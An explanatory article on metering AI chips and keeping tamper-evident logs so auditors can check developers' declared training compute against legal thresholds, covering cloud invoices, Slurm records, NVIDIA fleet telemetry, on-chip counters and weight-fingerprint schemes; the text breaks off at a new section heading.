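# Metering AI chips and keeping tamper-evident logs of their use

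## What an audit of training compute has to establish

Metering AI chips means having the processors that train AI models measure and record how much computation they do, so that someone other than their owner can check the amount later. This is still mostly a proposal. The records would go into a tamper-evident log, in which an inspector can detect any alterations. Such logs are of interest largely because several statutes attach duties to an AI model based on how much computation went into training it. The developer supplies that figure, and an audit of training compute independently checks it.

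An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100; others, such as Google's TPU, were designed for this from the start. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for a monitoring system, distinguishes AI chips from gaming GPUs, which have slower connections to one another. Connection speed matters because a large model needs thousands of chips working on it together. A cluster is a set of chips with connections fast enough for that, and a training run is the job it performs. The model begins as a huge collection of more or less random numbers, called parameters or weights. The cluster feeds it data, measures its errors, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. The chips exchange results throughout so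 that they all work on the same model.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate.) Total operations can be compared across different hardware, whereas a count of chips means little without the hours they ran, and cost changes with prices. The total is also a rough indicator of what a model can do, though Shavit grants that extrapolations from compute do not reliably predict a model's practical capabilities. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a model stayed under some number of operations does not establish whether the limit addressed the danger. So even a perfect audit of compute establishes only the number of operations, and the reasons to care about that number have to come from elsewhere.

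### Two ways of counting

One way to count starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The peak is the manufacturer's figure for the chip's full speed. Utilisation, or MFU (model FLOP utilisation), is the arithmetic the model requires divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak in the same time. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data, one another and repairs.

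An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it does about 396 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.42 × 10^18 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 70 million chip-hours, which is about 8,000 years on one chip or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

The other way starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

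The formula of six operations per parameter per token applies to a dense transformer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, "dense" means that every parameter is used to process every token, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the parameter count in the formula is the number used per token, not the total.

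The two formulas are useful together because they draw on different evidence. The machine formula needs an inventory of chips and a record of their hours. The model formula needs accurate information about the model's design and data, for which the auditor depends on the developer. If both describe the same run, they should roughly agree once utilisation is accounted for, but utilisation is the hardest term to determine from an inventory. The same 70 million chip-hours amount to 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%, so an auditor who knows only the chip-hours cannot tell whether the run crossed a 10^26 threshold. The auditor also needs to know the number format, because an H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

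### The thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must notify the European Commission. The cluster in the example would exceed that threshold in about three days. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning in the total. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

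The United States also briefly had a federal threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would restore some federal reporting. Developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

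All these thresholds rely on self-reports. The developer counts its own operations, under whatever counting rules the regulator has published, and decides whether the total is above the threshold. The European Commission can demand documents, but the developer wrote them, and chips now in use keep no sealed log to check them against.

A newer American rule sets a threshold on computing capacity. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued the rule to stop companies from reaching restricted American chips by renting them in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a company with headquarters in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".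 This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, and the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Training compute accumulates as the chips run, and at 40% utilisation 760 H100s reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year.

### Quantity, attribution and completeness

An auditor checking a declared figure for training compute must establish how much computation the chips did, whether that computation belonged to one training run, and whether the records leave out any chips. These questions are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

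Metering most directly helps establish the quantity of compute. If a chip counted its own operations, or something closely related to them, auditors could use a measurement instead of the assumed 40% in the example.

The legal thresholds apply to models, but a chip's counter registers work of every kind. A cluster that spends a month answering users' questions performs an enormous number of operations without training anything. A single model may also be trained in ten stretches of 10^25 FLOP, on different clusters and in different months, and each stretch alone looks like a run a tenth of the size. The auditor therefore needs records that link work on many chips and dates to the same model. Shavit's design makes this link through the model's weights. The chip's firmware, its lowest layer of software, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in memory. The developer keeps a transcript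 of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions, and the developer and the auditor then check that retraining from the transcript would have led to the snapshot.

A perfect meter on 90,000 of the example cluster's 100,000 chips gives no information about the other 10,000, and 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. The remedy at a known site is compute accounting, which means showing how all of the facility's available chip-hours were used, so that no large run can be concealed in unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues separate this from the task of showing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. That seems right, since logs from known sites cannot show whether unknown ones exist. Shavit assigns the second task to tracking chips through the supply chain, and concedes that hundreds of thousands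 were already in circulation, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to locate. Those chips limit how small a run any such system could reliably detect.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even rules that don't mention compute depend on the same accounting. Suppose a company promises to wait some months before using a new model internally. An auditor can confirm this on the chips it can see, but the promise gives little assurance if the company has others. The argument is strong within its scope, but it raises the standard that the accounting must meet, because a modest amount of unrecorded capacity, too small for a frontier training run, might be enough to run a finished model.

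### Who might misreport

Shavit models the party under inspection as a "covert adversary", one that may gain by breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. On this assumption, a log has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but it doesn't have to make cheating impossible. How hard cheating is to detect depends on which of two parties is doing it.

A customer who rents chips controls its own code and data, the accounts it opens and what it tells the provider about the job. It does not control the machine's lowest software layers, the provider's bills or the electricity meter. The provider's record of how many chips the customer had, and for how long, is therefore decent evidence against the customer. It is much weaker evidence of what the job was, and when a customer rents from several providers, each sees only its own part of the work. The November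 export rule addresses some of this by covering access through intermediaries and counting together linked data centres that share workloads. According to National Law Review, exporters must keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers, and must treat a data centre's failure to supply enough information as a red flag.

All of that assumes the operator is honest. The operator owns or runs the chips, installs their software, sets their clocks, keeps the list of machines and can edit any file the machines write. Ordinary records therefore prove little by themselves when the operator could be dishonest, and the auditor needs evidence that the operator cannot alter unnoticed. Baker and colleagues look for such evidence in security features inside the chip, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power.

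Training compute is harder to audit when the developer runs its own data centre, because the party that declares the figure then controls every record behind it. This is common, since some of the largest AI developers run their own data centres. When a developer rents, the provider can serve as a second witness, although it has a commercial reason to keep a large customer happy. A metering proposal should state which of these parties it is meant to guard against, and whether it still works if the developer and provider collude.

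### Regulators and rival states

A domestic regulator has other tools besides the log. It can impose civil and criminal penalties, and it can require companies to keep records, as financial regulators do. It may also be able to question staff and compare invoices. It can therefore treat an ambiguous reading as a reason to open an inquiry, so a moderately accurate log may well be enough if it is hard to falsify.

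Most of this does not apply between rival states. The operator may be the other government or a company it protects, and no court can compel it. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for methods that work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. They also list untrusted suppliers as a problem for on-chip records, since a government may doubt a log from a chip its rival designed.

Rivals also have more to lose from the inspection itself. An essay in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute. A joint secretariat receives narrowly specified records, compares them with chip inventories and asks for access when something looks wrong. To judge whether a run stayed under the threshold, the secretariat might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and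 how busy they are. The same facts reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. The essay cites the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963 as a precedent. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate, not seismology. The treaty of that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

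A regulator checking a filed figure can also wait longer for the records than a state that wants advance warning. The example run takes 29 days, so logs collected quarterly could easily arrive after the model exists.

### The position in late 2026

These questions have moved quickly from research papers into politics. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, responded with a plan for verification technology that calls for a consortium of government and industry, shared test hardware, prize competitions, and research programmes at the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. IFP judges that none of the technologies is mature and that, by some optimistic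 counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

Governments have so far acted on related issues. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an American–Chinese dialogue that would cover the testing of models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that a redraft of the FRONTIER Act in Congress includes audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. Early in December, congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for the annual defence package, which had yet to pass. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Senator Elizabeth Warren said one purpose of the three bills was to tag exported chips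 to show which country they reach. Location data would help an auditor find missing chips but would not measure how much computation they perform.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most concrete scheme for measuring work. Each company would log every GPU-hour it uses, with the type of chip, the time and the kind of job. It would also estimate its idle capacity and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how its compute was divided between research, serving customers and other uses. An outside auditor would verify the report. The scheme is meant to measure the share of compute that goes to making models more capable, not the FLOP in one run, but both measurements need many of the same records. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create, and they argue that additional measures could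 hold the error to about 6%. That figure is their own estimate for a system nobody has yet built, and the scheme starts from logs the companies would keep themselves.

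## Billing, scheduler and fleet records that already exist

Companies already keep much of what Dean and Larsen would have them log, because cloud providers have to bill customers, administrators have to divide clusters among users, and technicians need to know when chips overheat. An auditor could ask for these records today and use them to work out the largest a training run could have been, but they are poor evidence of how much smaller the run actually was.

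### Cloud invoices

An invoice for rented chips identifies the account, the type of machine and the hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used interviews and published privacy policies to examine what large and small providers record. Providers bill on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours, and reserved machines in units from days to months. A customer would find it very difficult or impossible to alter these usage figures. Names, addresses and card details are easier to falsify, so an invoice is better evidence of how much someone rented than of who rented it.

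An auditor can calculate the most computation a customer could have done through an account by multiplying the number of chips by the billed time and by each chip's peak speed. If the result is below a legal threshold, the auditor can rule out that account, although the customer may have rented more chips elsewhere. If it is above, the invoice doesn't show whether the customer crossed the threshold, because a reserved machine costs the same whether it trains a model, answers users' questions or stands idle.

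Invoices are most useful for identifying the few customers who rent enough chips to matter. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That looks too high, because at the H100's 16-bit peak speed, about 38,000 chips would be enough for the same period and utilisation. A provider that checked only customers renting 60,000 or more would therefore miss some runs above the 10^26 threshold.

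### Scheduler accounting

A scheduler's records separate one job from another. Slurm, a program that many clusters use, queues jobs and assigns machines to them. Its *sacct* command prints an entry for each job, and the manual page, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists over a hundred fields that an entry can contain. This invented entry shows the ones that matter most for the size of a run:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
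|---|---|---|
| User | u1042 | Who submitted the job |
| Account | pretrain | The account the job ran under |
| Start | 2026-08-28T06:00:00 | When the job began |
| End | 2026-09-09T12:00:00 | When it ended |
| Elapsed | 12-06:00:00 | 12 days and 6 hours |
| NNodes | 2048 | Number of machines |
| AllocTRES | gres/gpu:h100=16384 | Chips assigned: 16,384 H100s |
| State | COMPLETED | Ended without reporting an error |
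| Restarts | 1 | Times the job went back into the queue |

Twelve days and six hours is 294 hours, which gives:

16,384 chips × 294 hours = 4,816,896 chip-hours

4,816,896 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is an upper bound for 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation the job did about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between that and the upper bound. The job crossed the threshold if utilisation was above 58%, or above 29% if it used 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 runs twice as fast. This entry therefore rules out a run of 10^26 FLOP but doesn't show whether the job crossed the European threshold.

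The gap exists because Slurm records how long a job held its chips, and a job holds all of them even when they are idle. Slurm's CPUTime field, which covers a machine's ordinary processors, is the elapsed time multiplied by the number of processors, so it grows at the full rate even when the job does nothing. The state COMPLETED doesn't show that anyone trained a model, since a test that produced nothing useful can end in the same state.

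A request for records should cover every attempt at a job, because *sacct* by default prints only the latest attempt if the job has gone back into the queue. Suppose that before this job's single restart, the first attempt held the same chips for 8 days and 4 hours until a machine failed. Including it adds 3.2 million chip-hours, which raises the upper bound to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the estimate at 40% utilisation to 1.1 × 10^25, over the European threshold. Some of that work may be duplicated, because training usually resumes from the last saved copy and the chips repeat whatever came after it. Whether repeated operations count depends on the regulator's counting rules, but the auditor has to know about the first attempt to raise the question.

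Other gaps come from how a site configures Slurm. In the SchedMD support ticket *sacct cannot print GPU usage information*, a site's job records included GPU counts only after it changed its configuration to request them. Administrators can also purge old entries, and according to SchedMD, Slurm does not archive purged job records unless told to. Work started outside Slurm leaves no entry, so the ceiling applies only to individual jobs, not to the whole cluster.

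### NVIDIA's monitoring software

Fleet telemetry measures chip activity more directly than billing or scheduler records do. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced an optional service for monitoring large numbers of its GPUs. It said the software could not change how a GPU operates and that its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switch. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is generally available and free to owners and operators of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and to cloud tenants. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine. NVIDIA (2026) lists its GPU readings as power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors. NVIDIA's *Architecture* page shows that each reading passes from the chip through its driver and two layers of monitoring software to the agent. The agent can send the reading to NVIDIA's cloud service or write it to a local file.

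An auditor could use these readings to replace some of the assumed utilisation with a measured figure. If the 16,384 chips in the invented record had been almost idle for three of the twelve days, telemetry should show it. Telemetry does not identify the model or the purpose of the work, but an auditor could connect the readings to a job by matching machine names and times against the Slurm entry. The utilisation that a chip reports also differs from the MFU in the machine formula, because a chip can be busy without doing the arithmetic that the model requires.

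The operator controls the agent. By default, it exports readings every minute and keeps them on the machine for 24 hours. The operator can lengthen the export interval to a day, leave out the metrics, or switch off individual monitoring components, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration* page. NVIDIA's service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. The customer sorts machines into "compute zones", which represent locations. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that the service can pinpoint where each GPU is operating, but the zone in an inventory report is a label the customer assigned. Jacobs also doubts that the software could do much against smuggling, since an operator can decline to install it, and the same objection applies to using it as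 a meter.

By default, the agent also collects evidence about each GPU's integrity and configuration once a day, which the GPU signs using certificates stored on it. An NVIDIA service compares this evidence with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA supports this process, called attestation, on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. None of the chips in the invented record could provide it. On newer chips, a daily pass should help an auditor confirm that the enrolled GPUs are genuine and running known firmware. However, NVIDIA describes no such signature on the usage readings, which pass through software on the operator's own machines.

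In November 2026 NVIDIA added a tool, written by Google, that records which AI software is running on Kubernetes, a system for running packaged programs across a cluster. For each AI job it recognises, the tool produces a "bill of materials" listing the model and software in use. *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026) explains that the tool looks for both distributed training jobs and programs that serve finished models. It also marks whether someone declared the model in the job's settings, the tool inferred it, or the details remain unresolved. An auditor could use this to learn what a job was, which neither an invoice nor a utilisation reading shows.

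According to NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026), the inventory tool lists a job only if it is of a supported type, carries a recognised sign of AI, and runs in a part of the cluster that has opted in. The tool does not measure how much computation the job did. Two standard configurations include it by default, both for inference (running finished models). NVIDIA's optional signature covers the cluster's setup files but not the inventory records.

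Messenger acknowledges that administrators with enough access can alter or drop ordinary logs. Google addresses this by letting the tool create files in cloud storage but never overwrite them, and Messenger calls the stored records "cryptographically immutable". That term is too strong for the mechanism described, because a ban on overwriting depends on permissions, and in an audit the person who sets them may work for the company under inspection.

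### Cloud providers as record keepers

Heim and colleagues argue that the law should give cloud providers a formal role in overseeing AI developers, much as it requires banks to identify their customers and airlines to keep passenger records. Providers would protect models against theft, keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Record keeping is the easiest of these duties to introduce because providers already collect most of the data. Regulators could see summary figures on request, while the details would stay confidential unless an investigation or court case required them.

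Verification requires more of the provider. A developer might say it used its chips to train several small models instead of one large one. The provider would then check that claim against the pattern of use, such as how many chips worked together and how steadily. The most direct evidence that this is feasible comes from six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, which indicated that providers often already collect such data to improve their services.

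The experimental evidence is weaker. Researchers trained a classifier on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and it distinguished ten types of model with 95% accuracy. Identifying the type of model does not establish whether the chips were training it or serving it to users. Heim and colleagues add that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm leads to a report to a regulator.

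Google and Alibaba have also released traces, which are records of jobs on their own clusters. Such traces can show how large jobs are, how often they fail and how long chips sit idle. But the studies that Heim and colleagues cite from Google, Alibaba and Microsoft appeared between 2019 and 2022, before today's largest training clusters existed, so an auditor would have little reason to apply their failure or idle rates to the 16,384 chips in the invented record.

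The United States started to write part of this role into its rules. Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to implement this. They would also have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers. The proposal did not cover domestic customers, and Heim and colleagues wanted to add those who used computing power on a frontier scale. The order separately required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. That provision covered developers with their own data centres, to whom customer checks do not apply.

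The order was rescinded in 2025, which removed the instructions behind both kinds of report. The November 2026 export rule has narrower record-keeping duties, which cover access to chips but not how much computation went into a model.

### Developers with their own data centres

Heim and colleagues want the duties of a cloud provider to apply to in-house computing, so that a developer cannot escape them by describing its use as internal. This would close a legal gap, but it would not create an independent record of use. The developer may have no outside invoice for the run. Its own administrators control the Slurm database, decide how long to keep entries, and choose whether to install NVIDIA's agent and what it sends.

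The records are still useful as detailed claims that others can test. Scher and Thiergart propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that a data centre keep a registry of its chips' activities as the basis for compute accounting. Slurm entries could supply much of that registry. Outsiders would still have to verify it, for instance by rerunning part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart concede are hard to provide. They add that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. An inspector who counts the chips in the building can check the number of chips in a Slurm entry, but not how many hours they were used.

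## Choosing what each chip should record

An auditor who does not want to rely on the operator's files would need the chips themselves to record how long they ran and what they did. AI chips already count many events, such as arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips, because programmers use the counts to find out why code runs slowly. But O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the user can reset these counters, so an auditor cannot rely on them. An auditor needs a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Flash memory can hold that value, but it is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest saving the count about once an hour, with a capacitor to power a last save if the electricity fails.

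### What a chip could count

Current chips already have a counter or sensor for several of the quantities below, so the cost for those is in preventing the operator from tampering with the readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also lists, as one of its on-chip options, a proposal to build the memory-traffic monitor into the memory modules beside the processor. The costs and sensitivities are rough judgements because no AI chip on sale has a sealed meter.

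| Quantity | What an auditor learns | What stays unknown | Hardware cost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered-on hours | The most the chip could have done | Whether it did anything | Very low: a clock and protected storage | Low for one chip; the sum shows the size of the fleet |
| Active cycles | How long the chip was busy | How much arithmetic it did | Low | Low to moderate: shows how busy a site is |
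| Matrix operations, by number format | The arithmetic the chip executed | Which model it was for, and whether it was training | Low to moderate: a protected counter for each format | Moderate: shows how efficient the developer's software is |
| Memory traffic | With the operation count, a hint of training or serving | The total arithmetic | Moderate | Moderate to high: hints at the model's design |
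| Bytes sent to other chips | Whether the chip worked as part of a group | Which chips received the data | Low for a total; higher if the chip must identify each recipient | Moderate to high: hints at how the developer splits up a model |
| Energy | A rough check on the other readings | The number format and the purpose | Low: chips already have power sensors | Low as an hourly total; high if read many times a second |
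| Job identifier | Which chips the operator says worked together | Whether the label is true | Very low | Low for a random code; high for a customer's name |
| Firmware version | Which software produced the readings | Whether that software has flaws | Low on chips that support attestation | Low, though an old version may advertise a weakness |
| Fingerprint of model weights | Which model was in memory | How much work produced it | High | Very low for the fingerprint; very high for the records that explain it |

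Matrix operations come closest to what the legal thresholds count, because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Serving a finished model uses the same multiplications, but memory traffic helps tell the two apart. When serving users, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, although one read can cover many users at once. In training, one read typically covers thousands of tokens. A chip that moves a lot of data for little arithmetic is therefore probably serving users.

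### Executed and declared operations

Even a perfect count of matrix operations would rarely equal the figure a developer declares. Developers often calculate that figure as six operations per parameter per token, while the chip counts the operations it actually executes.

Recomputation usually causes the largest difference. As a model processes text, it produces intermediate results, called activations, which the chips need again when they work out how to adjust the parameters. Storing all the activations takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recompute them later. If the chips recompute all the activations, they do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Padding also adds operations, because chips process text in blocks of fixed length and do arithmetic on the blanks at the end of short passages. Repeating steps after a failure adds more.

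Sparsity can reduce the arithmetic a chip does below what the formula for a dense model implies, because some chips can skip multiplications when a weight is zero. A counter's designer has to decide whether to count the skipped multiplications. Number formats raise a similar problem. An 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one each count as one operation, but an H100 does the 8-bit one in half the time. If a meter recorded only active cycles, an auditor who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would therefore miss half the operations in an 8-bit run.

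Suppose a developer trains a dense model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The chips recompute all activations, padding adds 5% to the tokens, and the cluster repeats 4% of its steps after failures. Half of the executed operations use 8-bit numbers and the rest use 16-bit numbers.

| Counting choice | Total |
|---|---|
| Six operations per parameter per token | 0.90 × 10^26 |
| Add recomputed activations | 1.20 × 10^26 |
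| Add padding | 1.26 × 10^26 |
| Add repeated steps | 1.31 × 10^26 |
| Count each 8-bit operation as half | 0.98 × 10^26 |

The first and last methods put the run under a threshold of 10^26, and the other three put it over. The last method weights operations by the length of their numbers, as the November export rule does in measuring a chip's capacity. The difference between methods could also mislead an auditor, who might compare a declared 0.90 with a metered 1.31 and suspect a second, undeclared run. It therefore seems best for the chip to record the operations it executed in each format, without conversion. The developer can then explain the difference, and the auditor can recalculate if the rules change.

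### Three levels of verification

How much a chip must record depends on the claim an auditor wants to check. Drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, O'Gara and colleagues distinguish compute accounting, workload classification and detailed workload verification. They describe what each would require but do not present a working system.

Compute accounting here means signed measurements of the computation in a training run, which is narrower than a balance of all of a facility's chip-hours. It requires protected meters and a pair of cryptographic keys generated by the chip. The chip signs each reading with the private key, which never leaves the chip, and the auditor checks the signature with the public key. A small security module can do the signing. The signature shows only that the reading came from that chip, so the path from the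 meter to the module also needs protection, because the module will sign a reading even if it was altered on the way.

Workload classification separates AI from other work, and training from serving. Signs of a large training run include the number of chips, how steadily they work, and regular patterns of communication between them. An auditor could write rules based on these signs or train a classifier on them, using data from the chips or from the network switches. The classifier would have to stay accurate when an operator tries to disguise a job, and it would need records from every site the job used. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether counters would be enough or the monitor would have to read the chip's memory, which would increase the risk of leaks.

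Detailed workload verification checks the content of the work, such as whether the training data included material on building weapons or whether the developer ran a promised safety test. The usual proposal is to run the check inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. In a large run, this protection would have to cover many chips, only some of which handle the training data directly. Existing versions can slow the work down, and their designers did not plan for an owner with unsupervised physical access.

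Checking compliance with a FLOP threshold requires counting the compute used and classifying workloads well enough to exclude compute used to serve users. Neither the count nor the classification shows whether work in March and work in June went into the same model.

### Fingerprints of the weights

Shavit's proposal is meant to supply that link. It works in five steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware pauses a chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the operator's storage. The timing is random so that the operator cannot prepare for it.
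2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. It keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the auditor trusts.
3. The developer keeps the training transcript, including the order in which the model received the data and full copies of the weights from intervals during the run. The auditor receives only hashes of these files.
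4. Later, the auditor inspects a random sample of chips, reads their hashes and asks for the weights and the transcript behind each one.
5. On a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, they rerun selected stretches of the training. The results should come close to the saved copies, though hardware noise prevents an exact match.

The method works because each chip's fragment of the model contains millions or billions of weights, and a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same values. A transcript that passes the checks traces the model back to its random starting weights, through every cluster and month of training. The auditor can then use a formula to calculate how many operations the whole run required. This total doesn't measure the operations the chips actually executed, so a meter would still be useful for finding work that no transcript explains. The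 auditor can also use the transcript to check compliance with rules about data and training methods, which a meter cannot check.

Saving fingerprints of the weights takes considerable time and storage. Shavit's sample calculations assume that each chip saves one every ten days on average. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that means some chip pauses roughly every nine seconds. If all the others had to wait half a second each time, the cluster would lose about 6% of its time. Less frequent fingerprints would reduce the loss, but the auditor would have to inspect more chips. Each full copy of the weights may take up terabytes, and the developer has to keep it until the inspection. Small runs need transcripts as well, because the auditor can't tell from a fragment of weights how large a run it came from.

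Several problems remain unsolved. The firmware has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. It also has no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt for now. The most serious problem is checking the transcripts. Researchers have already fooled earlier schemes for proving that someone trained a model, and nobody has a method that is both efficient and provably secure. Developers could partly address this by committing to their data before training starts, but it is unclear how this could work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during the run.

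Another way to connect operations to a model is to keep a running total. In the design that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interim Report*, a secure processor beside each AI chip attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. The next processor adds the computation done on its own chip, so the final weights come with a total for the whole run. This would avoid retraining, but it would take new hardware, and it is an open question how to combine receipts without counting operations twice. The processors would also have to authenticate the traffic between chips. Petrie and colleagues base their estimate for encrypting that traffic on a link speed of 900 billion bytes a second and about 60 operations per byte. That comes to 5.4 × 10^13 operations a second, or roughly 3% of an H100's 8-bit capacity, unless dedicated circuits do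 the work.

### Whether a total is enough between rivals

A total in FLOP is "not sufficient" for an agreement between rival states, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026. The agreement might allow only approved models, or ban an approved model from certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. A model does much the same arithmetic whether it writes propaganda or a recipe, so a count of operations could not reveal a banned use. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. Devices on the network cables would hash the traffic, and the two sides would rerun random samples of the work inside the data centre.

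The argument is convincing for rules like these, but it does not show that a meter is inadequate for a rule that directly limits FLOP. Coarse meters are cheaper, since they build on counters that chips already have, and an hourly total contains no weights, training data or customers' text. Cankaya's system would send only hashes out of the building, but the operator would have to store or reproduce all the hashed traffic and give a checking system access to samples of it. Shavit notes that in arms control the strictest verification measures may make states less likely to comply. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and serving, among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that a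 first system only has to produce enough signal for a warning, and suggests building it around workload classification.

Meters would be slow to deploy, which offsets some of this advantage. A sealed counter has to be part of the chip, and new chips take years to design and install. Cankaya's system, which is still a draft, is meant to be added to existing data centres within weeks or months. Its target cost is less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally under 1%.

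### A minimal record

For a domestic law with a threshold in FLOP, one short record per chip per hour would cover most of what an auditor needs:

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Chip identifier | Matches the record to one chip in the inventory |
| Sequence number | Leaves a visible gap if a record is missing |
| Start and end time | Places the work within a declared run and allows comparison with invoices and scheduler entries |
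| Active cycles, lifetime total | Shows idle time and limits how many operations are plausible |
| Matrix operations in each number format, lifetime totals | Measures the quantity, under whichever counting rule applies |
| Bytes sent to other chips, lifetime total | Helps separate large joint jobs from small ones |
| Job code | Groups the chips that the operator says worked together |
| Hash of the firmware | Identifies the software that took the readings |
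| Weight fingerprint, empty in most records | Connects the work to a particular model |
| Signature | Shows that this chip produced the record and that nobody has changed it since |

Lifetime totals are safer than hourly ones because they still include the work done during any period whose records are missing. If three days of records disappear and the total for 16-bit operations rises by 10^20 over those days, the auditor still knows that the chip averaged about 39% of its peak. The job code should be random so that the log does not name customers. The weight fingerprint could stay empty until someone solves the problem of checking transcripts. In the meantime, a regulator would have to rely on job codes and the developer's own files to connect the parts of a run.

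The format leaves out powered-on hours, which add little to the times and active cycles it already records. It also omits memory traffic, which would improve classification but reveal more about the model's design. Energy measurements are more useful when taken outside the chip, because they can then serve as a check on the chip's own readings.

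## How far a chip's own counters can be trusted

Today's AI chips can supply readings for several fields of such a record. But the operator can alter a reading after it leaves the chip, and some counters don't measure what their names suggest.

### From the chip to the auditor

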